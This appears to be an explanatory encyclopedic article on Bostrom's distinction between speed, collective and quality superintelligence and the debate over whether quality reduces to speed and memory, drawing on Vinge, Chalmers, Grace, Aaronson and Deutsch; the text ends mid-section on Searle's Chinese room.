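# Speed, Collective and Quality Superintelligence

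## Three ways a mind could exceed a human one

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts a mind as superintelligent when it thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and a chess program beats everyone at chess, but neither is a superintelligence because neither can draft a contract or plan an experiment.

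The definition does not specify how a superintelligence would be superior. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms: speed, collective and quality superintelligence. In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book that year, compared them to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. Speed and quality seemed to her plain ways for a mind to be better, but greater numbers seemed more like a means of becoming faster or better. Her doubt about whether collective superintelligence belongs alongside the other two recurs in several of the later disputes.

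### The three definitions

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. Later arguments depend on this wording, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) is among the papers that quote it in full. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as that brain does, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. It would still think as a human does, presumably with the same blind spots.

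A collective superintelligence is a system "composed of a large number of smaller intellects" whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. Firms, academic fields and countries are familiar collectives on a lesser scale. Such a system improves when it gains more members, better members or better organisation. Bostrom thought that increasing the world's population by half would fall far short of producing a collective superintelligence.

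A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". This is the hardest of the three to define, since nobody has experience of a mind that is better in kind than the best human ones. Bostrom described the gap between such a mind and ours as at least as large as the gap between ours and a chimpanzee's or a dolphin's. In Grace's more practical summary, a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, but need not be better or faster at the tasks they can do. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) summarizes the three kinds as one that is like a faster human, one that is like a group of humans, and one that does what humans can't.

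Bostrom compared speed and quality superintelligence with a single human mind, but he compared collective superintelligence with the best cognitive system that now exists, which might be a large company or an entire scientific community. A set of AI programs that together matched the output of a thousand excellent engineers would far exceed any one person, but it would not be a collective superintelligence by his definition, because organisations of a thousand excellent engineers already exist. Whether a system counts as "super" therefore depends a good deal on the comparison class, meaning the humans it must exceed.

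### How the division came about

The idea of superintelligence is older than its division into speed, collective and quality forms. The statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His definition doesn't distinguish kinds of ultraintelligence, so a machine could meet it by any route. He treated speed and parallelism as engineering matters. In a remark quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he supposed that computer components might pulse a million times faster than the brain's, but still thought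 the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many things at once.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew the first clear distinction between kinds of superhuman mind in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a mind like ours that simply thinks faster "weak superhumanity", and a mind that surpasses ours in more than speed "strong superhumanity". He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what the strong form would be like, and illustrated it mainly by asking whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would ever reach a human insight. He also complained that many speculations about superintelligence relied on the weak form, when he thought the strong form was the better guide to what was coming.

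This scheme had no separate category for collectives, but Vinge treated a collective as something a superior mind might grow out of or be made of. He listed large computer networks that might "wake up" together with their users as one possible route to superhuman intelligence. He also guessed that a strongly superhuman mind would itself be a society of very competent parts.

Bostrom adopted Vinge's pair almost unchanged. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, a set of short answers posted to a mailing list, described "weak superintelligence" as a human-like brain running at an accelerated rate and "strong superintelligence" as an intellect both faster than a human brain and qualitatively superior. He cautioned that the line between them might not be at all clear-cut. A few weeks later a correspondent, Doug Bailey, asked whether a superintelligence could achieve anything that billions of human-level minds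 could not, given enough time and resources. Bailey's question was about the number of minds as much as their speed, but Bostrom's reply of September 1998 began with the weak and strong forms, neither of which is a group of minds. His 2014 book defined collective superintelligence separately, alongside the other two forms.

In between, the philosopher David Chalmers drew a related line in a different place. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, was concerned with two runaway processes. One is Good's intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last. The other is a speed explosion, an argument that Chalmers credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves AI programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The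 designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up as

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and on paper speed passes every limit by the end of the fourth year, although no machine along the way has become any cleverer.

Chalmers called the speed and intelligence explosions "logically independent", since either could happen without the other, but he also considered them together. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own subjective time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Ten generations then take slightly less than four calendar years, and the tenth successor is about a thousand times as fast as the first machine but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. Chalmers noted that the laws of physics would stop the process well short of infinity. He also assumed for simplicity that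 any system's intelligence can be given a number, which not everybody grants. A footnote mentions a third process, a "population explosion" in the number of artificial AI researchers, so speed, numbers and quality all appear in Chalmers's paper four years before Bostrom's book. Marcus Hutter wrote *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) partly to extend Chalmers's analysis, and one of his stated aims was to separate a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion.

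Bostrom and Chalmers define superintelligence differently, so they could agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent. For Bostrom, a human mind running a million times faster is a clear example of a speed superintelligence. It would not qualify for Chalmers, who stipulated that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. He reserved the word "superintelligence" for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

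### Serial and parallel work

Whether speed and numbers give the same advantage depends on the work. In serial work, each step depends on an earlier one. The fifth line of a long calculation uses the result of the fourth, so nobody can begin it early. Parallel work can be split among many workers, as when ten people search ten rooms for a lost key. Most real jobs include both kinds of work.

Suppose a job takes one ordinary worker 100 hours, of which 80 can be divided among several workers and 20 must be done in order. A worker ten times as fast finishes in 10 hours. Ten ordinary workers need 28 hours, 8 for the work they can share and 20 for the rest. A thousand need just over 20 hours, and adding more cannot bring the total below 20, whereas a single worker's time keeps falling as their speed increases.

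Grace compared speed and collective superintelligence in more general terms. Adding people helps only if the task can be divided, coordinating them takes effort, and no member of the group works as fast as the one fast mind. In her example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. She was inclined to conclude that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well. The best exception she could think of was that a group brings together people with different knowledge and approaches, but she thought that one fast mind could also vary its approach over time.

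A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Bostrom therefore estimates that anything a person does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred sequential steps. The brain compensates by running an enormous number of processes in parallel, as Good's "ultraparallel" machine would have done. A digital mind could combine this parallelism with long, fast sequences of steps.

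Quality matters if the 100-hour job includes a step that no available worker can take, because then neither faster workers nor more of them could finish the job. People disagree about whether such steps exist or whether every apparent one is really a long series of easier steps.

### What "distinct" can mean

Writers who ask whether the three kinds are distinct often have different questions in mind. Some may be asking about definitions. Two kinds are distinct in definition if a system could fit one description and not the other, and it is hard to deny that the three kinds pass this test. The distinction matters in practice. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* proposes keeping an AI safe by restricting its memory, clock speed or electricity so that it cannot outrun a person, but concedes that a machine restricted in this way might be no faster than a human and still be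 qualitatively superintelligent. Chalmers's claim of logical independence is also about definition, and it does not imply that one of the two explosions would occur without the other in practice.

It is more contentious whether speed and quality superintelligence differ in ability. They do only if a quality superintelligence can do some tasks that a human-like mind cannot do at any speed. One participant in Grace's reading group raised a difficulty with this in the comment thread *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*. A patient human can work, very slowly, through the steps of a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that is thought able to carry out any computation. So a quality superintelligence would seem to be just a radically faster human, and the commenter asked how it then differed from a speed superintelligence.

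That objection does not affect the definitions. It does bear on ability, but how much it proves depends on whether "can" means in principle or in practice. A calculation that would take a person a million years by hand is possible in principle but useless in practice. Bostrom allows for this by describing problems as beyond the other two kinds "for all practical purposes", so the reply that a human could solve them given unlimited time and paper does not contradict him.

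The three kinds can also be compared by convertibility, or whether a system of one kind can turn into, or build, a system of another. Bostrom expected that any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others, which is what he meant by saying that their indirect reach is equal. He also thought that a collective whose members became integrated closely enough could end up as a single mind and a quality superintelligence. *Human ≠ AGI* goes further, arguing that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could achieve all three kinds and that there is therefore no difference between AGI and superintelligence. But a system that could become superintelligent in five years is not yet superintelligent, and those five years may matter a great deal to the people living through them.

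Much of the later dispute depends on which of these senses a writer intends. Writers who hold that quality is "only" speed and memory are usually making a claim about ability in principle. Those who insist on three kinds may be defending the definitions, or making a claim about ability within a human lifetime, so the two sides can argue without actually disagreeing.

### The division and the AI systems of 2026

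Vinge and Chalmers were writing about hypothetical machines, but the AI models of late 2026 already have some of the relevant features. They work fast, they run as many instances (separate copies of one model) at once, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and that more computing power can speed up thinking either by running the steps faster or by running more of them in parallel. Similar instances can also directly share what they learn, including the numerical adjustments that training makes to a model, which no human team can do. One possible superintelligence the paper describes is a vast collective of nearly identical agents that continuously share knowledge.

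Such a collective would be both fast and numerous, but its thinking might or might not be qualitatively better than that of the people who built it. This difference matters for any attempt to keep the collective within bounds, because a hardware limit directly restricts the speed and number of instances but may do very little to restrict how well each one thinks.

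## The case for three separate kinds

Bostrom distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence because he thought each would do well at tasks the other two do badly. He had outlined the idea in a short 2009 piece for the website Edge. He wrote that machines would process information faster than brains and might have better architectures and learning algorithms. They would also be easy to copy, and each copy could start with everything its predecessors had learned. He guessed that better design, though harder to predict, might matter more than speed or memory. In his 2014 book, he treated these advantages as separate kinds of mind and tried to work out which tasks each could do.

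### A fast mind in a slow world

The faster a mind runs, the slower outside events seem to it. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes at length Bostrom's example of a mind running at ten thousand times human speed while a friend drops a teacup. The mind watches the cup sink towards the carpet and has time to order a new one, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before it lands. Bostrom's estimate that the fall would seem to last "several hours" is a little generous, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem like 75 minutes at that speed. But a friend who took five seconds to answer a question would seem to take about fourteen hours.

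Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses gather at least a billion. A person talking to Bostrom's fast mind would give it roughly one bit every 17 minutes of the mind's subjective time.

Such a mind might cope by being very small, as Grace notes in *Superintelligence 5*, or by living in a virtual world. Distance would still cause delays. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, which a mind running a million times faster than ours would experience as more than 18 hours.

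A member of Grace's reading group suggested picturing a tenfold speedup in thought as physics slowing down tenfold while people stay the same. Plants then grow ten times more slowly, and moving goods costs about ten times as much per kilometre, while email hardly changes. Another member pointed out that a superintelligent drug developer would still have to wait years to learn a drug's long-term effects on patients. Sandberg (2018) warned that fast decisions are not necessarily better, because they may rest on little data. Bostrom's emulation that does a thousand years of intellectual work in a day can therefore keep up that rate only on work that needs nothing new from outside, such as writing proofs or programs.

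### Neurons and processors

Bostrom thinks such speeds are possible because computer parts are much faster than the brain's. A processor runs at 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times a neuron's 200 firings a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second at best, while processing cores can communicate by light at 300 million metres a second, which is 2.5 million times as fast.

Slow signals also limit the size of a brain. If any two parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, they can be at most 0.6 metres apart, the distance a nerve signal covers in 5 milliseconds. Bostrom's upper limit for a biological brain that works at this pace is about 0.11 cubic metres, the volume of a sphere 0.6 metres across. His limit for an electronic system is 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet.

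The ten-million ratio compares a chip's clock speed with a neuron's firing rate, which is different from comparing thinking speeds. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that no useful computation finishes in one clock tick. On the A100, a chip widely used by AI developers, reaching the nearest store of data takes about 30 ticks and reaching the next takes 200 to 350. The ratio's figure for neurons may also be too low, since Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient* gives the highest firing rate as about 1,000 spikes a second. At that firing rate, if a trip to the slower store is the fair counterpart of a spike and the chip's clock runs at a billion ticks a second, the ratio drops from ten million to between 3,000 and 5,000.

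The number of parts matters too. A brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, all working at once. A single processor running at 2 billion cycles per second, updating one simulated neuron per cycle, would need 50 seconds to update them all. A brain at its peak could do this 200 times a second, so the simulation would run ten thousand times slower. Running it ten thousand times faster than the brain would take a hundred million such processors, perfectly coordinated. Fast parts therefore make a fast mind possible only in enormous numbers, and Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of computers. His comparison of neuron and processor speeds is strongest for work that cannot be divided among many parts, where having many neurons does not help.

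### Work that splits

Collectives are suited to a different sort of job. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes Bostrom's view that they excel where people can pursue solutions to sub-problems "in parallel" and the solutions can be "verified independently". The second condition matters as much as the first. A thousand people can hunt for a counterexample to a conjecture about whole numbers, because each can search a different range and anyone can check a candidate without knowing what the others are doing. They cannot write a novel by taking a page each, because the quality of page 600 depends on the pages before it. Bostrom doubted that an office building full of hacks could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone.

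Bostrom still thought that a large enough population could achieve a great deal. He imagined MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein turns up once in every 10 billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive at the same time. He counted this civilisation as a loosely integrated collective superintelligence.

Copies of a program could work together better than people do. Human groups waste effort because their members want different things. Bostrom thought that a "copy clan", a set of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid this problem. A billion copies could also periodically pool their memories, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. He expected the first brain emulations to be an exception, because they would have no common format for exchanging memories.

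Organisations are rarely quick, though. Grace gives the example of the American retailer Target. If somebody steals chewing gum from one of its shops, an employee can react only as fast as any other person could, and the company as a whole adds no new thinking at that moment. Its managers did their thinking months or years earlier, when they decided on the procedures and put an employee there.

### Better in kind

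Bostrom had no example of a mind better in kind than ours, so he argued for quality superintelligence from minds that lack something we have. Other animals have no complex language, make few tools and plan poorly over long periods. He then tried to rule out computing power and numbers as explanations for this gap. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their heads than we do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies. Intensive training by humans has not given chimpanzees or dolphins our abilities. Yet small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of the distinctively human abilities without a large civilisation around them. He concluded that much of the difference must come from the particular architecture of the human brain.

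Grace was not convinced by the example of hunter-gatherers. Even a small band inherits knowledge that earlier generations passed on in language, so it belongs to a larger collective than its numbers suggest. She argued that hunter-gatherers might look just as they do if humans merely had an unusual gift for learning from one another. Her objection doesn't apply to the examples of whales and ants, which are good evidence that neither computing power nor numbers is enough to produce human thought, but weaker evidence that there are levels of thought above ours that no amount of human thinking could match.

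Bostrom's other analogy is with people who lack one particular ability. People with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise simple tunes but perform normally in most other respects. He also mentions people with autism spectrum disorders who have marked difficulties with social understanding but do well elsewhere. Such narrow gaps would be hard to explain if general processing power were all that mattered, so some abilities seem to need specialised circuits.

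If one brain can lack a talent that others have, there may be talents that every human brain lacks. Bostrom called these possible but non-realised cognitive talents, and he thought that a system with no more computing power than a brain could gain enormously from having them. He argued that without the circuits for language, our species might have been just another ape living in the forest, and that gaining new circuits as valuable as those would make us superintelligent.

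A member of the reading group gave the example of a "codic cortex", an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It would be a part of the mind devoted to modelling what computer code will do, much as our visual system models a scene. Programmers can prove by hand that a program is correct, but this is so laborious that they usually write the code and fix the bugs afterwards. A mind with a codic cortex might see a bug as easily as we see a chair. Still, a patient person could do the proof by hand, and reasons like this lead some writers to say that quality is only speed and memory.

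Memory may offer another route to quality. Human working memory holds about four or five chunks of information, and Bostrom thought that a machine with room for more might directly grasp relationships that people can only work through step by step. Grace replied that a sheet of paper already gives us much of the benefit, although extra working memory could be better integrated. One of her commenters suggested that our working memory might be so small because the brain has to try every ordering of the items it holds. Five items have 120 orderings and nine have 362,880, so four extra items would then need about 3,000 times as much processing.

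Bostrom's phrase "vastly qualitatively smarter" doesn't specify what better thinking consists of, and one commenter called the definition circular. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) offers a more definite account, drawn from research on human experts. A novice reasons through the options one by one and often does badly because they don't know which facts matter. An experienced firefighter recognises the kind of fire and usually knows at once what to do. In an unfamiliar case, the firefighter can mentally simulate what would happen, such as where a rescue harness would put dangerous force on a trapped person. On this account, expertise consists of good mental representations, and a novice wouldn't acquire them by going through the same poor options a thousand times faster.

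The paper also describes the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting contest in which the best entrants, the "superforecasters", outdid professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5, the superforecasters stood at 0.25 after the first year and the other entrants at 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. They had no special expertise on most of the questions, so their advantage was in how they thought. But one of their main techniques was to break a question down into what would have to happen for the answer to be yes, and what for it to be no. Other people can learn to do that if they have the time. The contest therefore doesn't show whether quality is something more than well-spent effort.

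### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom thought the three kinds differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks a system can do with its present abilities. Other things being equal, a speed superintelligence does best at long series of steps that must be done in order. A collective superintelligence does best at tasks that can be divided or that need many perspectives and skills. He thought quality superintelligence the most capable "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that the other two, for practical purposes, could not. He did not claim a strict ranking. A mind a million times as fast as ours might well outdo one that was only moderately better in quality.

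The problems Bostrom reserved for quality superintelligence have many interdependent parts and no intermediate results that can be checked separately. They may also require concepts too deep or complicated for people to find or use. He suggested that some art, strategy and scientific breakthroughs might be like this, and perhaps philosophy. Philosophers may have made slow progress on its oldest questions only because the human brain is badly suited to them, in which case our greatest philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. These were guesses, and he said we cannot see clearly which problems belong on the list.

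Indirect reach also includes what a system could do after building other systems or improving itself. A speed superintelligence could spend its extra centuries on AI research and design a better kind of mind. The inhabitants of MegaEarth could improve their communications until they thought almost like a single mind. A quality superintelligence could invent faster hardware and run many copies of itself on it. Bostrom therefore treated the three kinds as equal in indirect reach.

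The three kinds are worth separating even though each could eventually create the others, which gives them the same indirect reach. Bostrom points out that present-day humanity also has this reach if we can eventually build some form of superintelligence, and nobody would call us superintelligent on that account. Equal indirect reach therefore doesn't erase the differences between minds. Any of the three could, however, create the others sooner than we could create any of them.

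The practical importance of the division therefore depends on how long the conversion takes. If a speed superintelligence could produce a quality superintelligence in an afternoon, few people would have reason to care which came first. But physical work could make the conversion take much longer. Suppose the new design needs chips that a factory takes three months to make. A mind running ten thousand times faster than ours would experience the delay as nearly 2,500 years, and everyone else would spend three months in a world with a speed superintelligence but no quality superintelligence.

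The claim of equal indirect reach also assumes that minds like ours can build minds better than ours. A speed superintelligence has only human abilities, by definition. If every way of designing a quality superintelligence required an idea that no human mind could form, extra speed would not help, and the indirect reaches would differ. The assumption is plausible because builders need not understand everything about what they build. Natural selection, for example, produced the human brain with no understanding at all. But those who think speed cannot supply quality have the most reason to question the assumption.

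### Whether a collective is a third kind

Grace's doubt about collectives is more convincing because speed seems able to substitute for numbers, but not the other way around. Suppose a hundred workers each do an hour's work on a task that splits cleanly. One mind a hundred times as fast could do their shares one after another, at 36 seconds each, and finish within the same hour without coordinating with anybody. The hundred workers have no similar way to speed up a task whose steps must be done in order.

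A fast mind can imitate a group only if it has enough memory to keep a hundred unfinished jobs apart and the work is mental. Ten people can search ten rooms at once, but a fast mind with one body has to walk from room to room at the speed its legs allow.

Grace herself raised the remaining exception, that a group has varied knowledge and approaches, and answered that one fast mind could supply the same variety over time. For knowledge, the arithmetic supports her answer. Learning a hundred professions at five years each would take 500 years at human speed, but a mind ten thousand times faster would finish in about 18 days, provided it could remember them all.

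Grace's answer works less well for differences in approach. Colleagues catch one another's mistakes partly because they think differently, and someone who studies a hundred fields brings the same habits of thought to each. Under Bostrom's definition, a speed superintelligence can do all that "a human intellect" can do, so whether it would have this problem depends on how one reads that phrase. If it means anything any human could do, the fast mind can think like each member of the group in turn, and Grace is right. But if it means one particular person's mind on faster hardware, a varied group keeps some advantage.

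Bostrom accepted part of the asymmetry. He wrote that some problems might be solvable by a quality superintelligence, "and perhaps by a speed superintelligence", but not by a loose collective unless it first made itself more intelligent. One of Grace's commenters proposed renaming the collective kind "highly parallel" intelligence, so that all three kinds are ways of being better. This makes the list tidier, though a fast enough mind could still do the parallel work by itself.

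A commenter in the same thread suggested a similar test for telling speed from quality, based on how long tasks take as a system improves. With steady gains in speed, the time for each task falls smoothly. With steady gains in quality, the time for some tasks can drop suddenly, as when a better method gives a precise answer that the old method could reach only with enormous effort. Another commenter replied that extra speed can also look like better quality, since anyone who can run more trials of an experiment can reduce its error rate. That makes it hard to tell the two apart from results alone.

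Grace's argument compares a collective superintelligence with an equally powerful speed superintelligence, which may not be available. Someone with one working AI program can get a hundred by running copies on a hundred times the hardware. The same hardware will not make a single copy a hundred times as fast, because some steps in its thinking have to wait for earlier ones. A fast enough mind might always be able to replace a collective, but developers may only be able to build the collective.

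## The view that quality is only speed and memory

A patient person could work out by hand the proof that a mind with a codic cortex would see at a glance. Some writers think every supposed advantage in quality is like this. On their view, no mind could have thoughts that we couldn't, although it might have them much sooner and keep more of them in view at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the physicist David Deutsch have each argued for a version of this view. Both rely on universality, a computer's ability to carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.

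### Turing's clerk

Alan Turing described his idealised computer in 1936, when a "computer" was still a person employed to do calculations, and he modelled the machine on such a person. It has a long paper tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a table of rules. At each step the machine reads a symbol and looks up the rule for that symbol and its current internal setting. The rule determines what the machine writes, which way it moves along the tape, and whether it changes its setting or stops.

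The machine can add one to a binary number with two rules, starting at the right-hand end. If the square holds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If the square holds a 0 or is blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it turns the last two 1s into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1, which leaves 1100 (twelve).

Turing then showed that a single machine could imitate all the others. A machine's table of rules is a string of symbols, so a universal machine can read the table from its tape and do whatever the original machine would do. This is why a laptop can run a chess program and then a tax program without any new parts.

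A person with a pencil, paper and the rules can act as the universal machine. At any moment they have to remember only where they are in the procedure, and no step requires insight. So a clerk could carry out any computation that a supercomputer can, given enough time and paper.

This applies to minds only if minds are a kind of computer. The Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, holds that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Deutsch makes a stronger claim about physics in an article on the Oxford Martin School's website. He writes that a program can in principle emulate anything the laws of physics require an object to do, to any desired precision. A brain is a physical object, so a program could do what a brain does. He says this universality was only a guess until he proved it in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation. Anyone who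 expects AI to match human thought already accepts something similar.

### Aaronson's ceiling

Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, was responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast that people would be uploading their brains to computers by about 2045. Aaronson thought this was possible in the long run. The one idea that gave him real trouble was that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. His argument has four steps, of which he leaves the third unstated:

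1. Some kinds of computer can do things that weaker kinds cannot.
2. Above a certain threshold this stops being true, and every machine can simulate every other, though some are slower.
3. People are already above the threshold, and future AIs will be too.
4. So a person could reproduce anything that such an AI does, only more slowly.

The weak machines he had in mind are finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal settings and no tape. An automaton with ten settings cannot check whether the brackets in a long formula match, because it loses count once they are nested too deeply. With a tape, it can count to any number. Adding a second tape, a larger alphabet or even quantum hardware to a Turing machine may save time, but it does not let the machine solve any new problems. None of these additions produces a machine as far beyond Turing's as Turing's is beyond the automaton. Aaronson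 concluded that a mind running ten thousand times faster than ours would be impressive, but that we could still follow its history "in extreme slow motion".

In the comments under the post, he accepted that such beings might operate a million times faster than he did. But the Church–Turing thesis made it hard for him to put them in a different "reference class" from himself, meaning the group of observers he should consider himself part of.

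The second step is solid mathematics and the third is reasonable, but the ceiling is easy to reach. The Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, is also universal if the grid is large enough, yet nobody thinks the grid understands anything. If something so simple reaches the ceiling, minds that reach it can still differ greatly, and sharing it with an AI does not guarantee that we could understand the AI.

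The phrase "slow motion" also suggests a recording of somebody who thinks as we do. That fits the case Aaronson describes, a human mind running on fast hardware. If the AI thinks in some other way, universality guarantees only that we could carry out its elementary steps one by one, which is far slower and may be far less informative.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch reached a similar conclusion by another route in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied with a dilemma:

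1. If another mind can understand something we cannot, then either we are short of speed and memory or we lack something else.
2. Tools can make up a shortage of speed and memory, as pencil and paper have done for centuries and computers do now.
3. If we lack something that no tool could supply, then part of the world is closed to us for good, and Deutsch treats this as a claim that the world is not explicable.
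4. The world is explicable.
5. So the only thing we could lack is speed and memory.

The third step is the weak one. Rees suggested that parts of reality might have explanations we could not grasp, not that they have none. Deutsch replies that a realm "explicable only to superhumans" is as arbitrary as the Greek myths, so accepting it is no better than accepting the myth of Persephone. This is a good reason not to explain a particular puzzle by calling it too deep for us, but a weaker reason to think that nothing is. A chimpanzee able to follow Deutsch's argument could have used it to conclude, wrongly, that no animal would ever understand more than chimpanzees do.

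Deutsch answers that people, unlike chimpanzees, have crossed a threshold. He calls a person a universal explainer, able to explain anything that can be explained, and thinks this ability arrived in one jump. Number systems illustrate such a jump to universality. A system that needs a new symbol for each larger number eventually runs out of symbols, but ten digits whose value depends on their position are enough to write every whole number, and an eleventh digit would not extend the range.

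The same example also supports his critics. The ten digits are universal for whole numbers, but they cannot represent a half without a decimal point or a fraction bar, and even then they cannot represent the square root of two exactly. A system can be universal for everything its users have thought of and still leave something out. Deutsch presents the single jump as a guess, writing that he "tentatively" assumes that the abilities involved cannot come separately.

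Deutsch also distinguishes computing something from explaining it. An ordinary computer is universal in Turing's sense, yet by Deutsch's account it explains nothing. In *Creative blocks*, he writes that what distinguishes human brains is "qualitatively different" from everything else that programs do, and that programmers cannot specify it in the usual way. The editor's introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) traces his view of explanation to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories are bold conjectures that evidence can test but cannot produce. Deutsch therefore believes that minds can differ in quality, but he thinks there is only one such difference and that humans have the higher kind of mind.

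### Extra hardware and missing software

Deutsch set out the argument again in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, this time separating hardware from software. On hardware, he said brains can run any program, within limits of speed and memory. He admitted that these limits matter. Some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. With 30 cities, checking every route at a billion routes a second would take about 140 trillion years, although cleverer methods are far faster.

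He argues that we can overcome these limits by adding technology to ourselves. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He says the same of specialised circuits. If somebody is born without the part of the brain that produces mathematical insight, an artificial device could replace it by computing the same electrical and chemical signals that the part would have exchanged with the rest of the brain.

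This is a direct reply to Bostrom's suggestion that every human brain may lack some valuable talent. If the talent depends on a circuit, we could build the circuit and connect it. But a person who needs a new brain part to grasp an idea cannot grasp it now. In Bostrom's terms, Deutsch has argued that humans and AIs have the same indirect reach, which Bostrom accepts. Deutsch has left open whether they have the same direct reach. Patel also doubted that people could expand the speed and memory of their brains so easily.

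Deutsch said that an ape could in principle be given a fully human intellect. This would require transferring the program from a human mind through intricate changes to individual neurons, and he thought that doing it would be highly immoral. He guessed that the ape's smaller memory would not be an obstacle, because we never use all of ours at once.

If Deutsch is right about apes, there can be a very large gap in understanding between two brains that differ mainly in software. No ape could close that gap by studying, however long it lived. A mind whose software was as far above ours as ours is above an ape's would be a quality superintelligence in any ordinary sense, even if someone could in principle rewrite our neurons to match. To rule out such a mind, Deutsch needs his claim that nothing lies above universal explanation, which the universality of hardware doesn't establish.

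Patel pressed Deutsch on differences among people. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, which means they cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that so many people could not all have defective brains, so the obstacle must be software, including what they know, what they want and the culture they grew up in. To show how motivation affects learning, he described a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, and relatives who had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wished to speak.

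Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, which is hard to explain if culture is the main cause. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unnoticed trait that leads different parents to treat them alike. That is possible, but nobody has identified the trait, and inherited differences between brains are the simpler explanation. People who think quality is only speed and memory don't need Deutsch's answer, because they can say that some people inherit faster brains or brains with more memory. They would then have to accept that differences in speed and memory can determine whether someone understands quantum computing in their lifetime.

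### Limited memory and mistakes

A real person is not a universal Turing machine, which has as much tape as it needs and never makes mistakes. People forget things, make mistakes and die. The lack of infinite memory is the lesser problem, because no AI has infinite memory either. To match a particular AI, a person needs only enough paper to record what that AI stores in memory.

Mistakes look like a more serious problem, but repeating each step can correct most of them. A clerk who gets one step in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of finishing a million steps correctly. If the clerk does each step five times and keeps the majority answer, an error gets through only about once in 100 million steps. The whole calculation is then right about 99 times in 100, for five times the work. This assumes that the clerk's errors are independent, and people tend to repeat their own mistakes,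 so it would be better to use five different clerks. Neither problem defeats universality as a claim about what is possible in principle, but both make the calculation take longer.

### Following the steps without understanding them

It is harder to get from carrying out a procedure to understanding it. The philosopher John Searle illustrated the difference in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese characters. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but the man does not understand any of the messages. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

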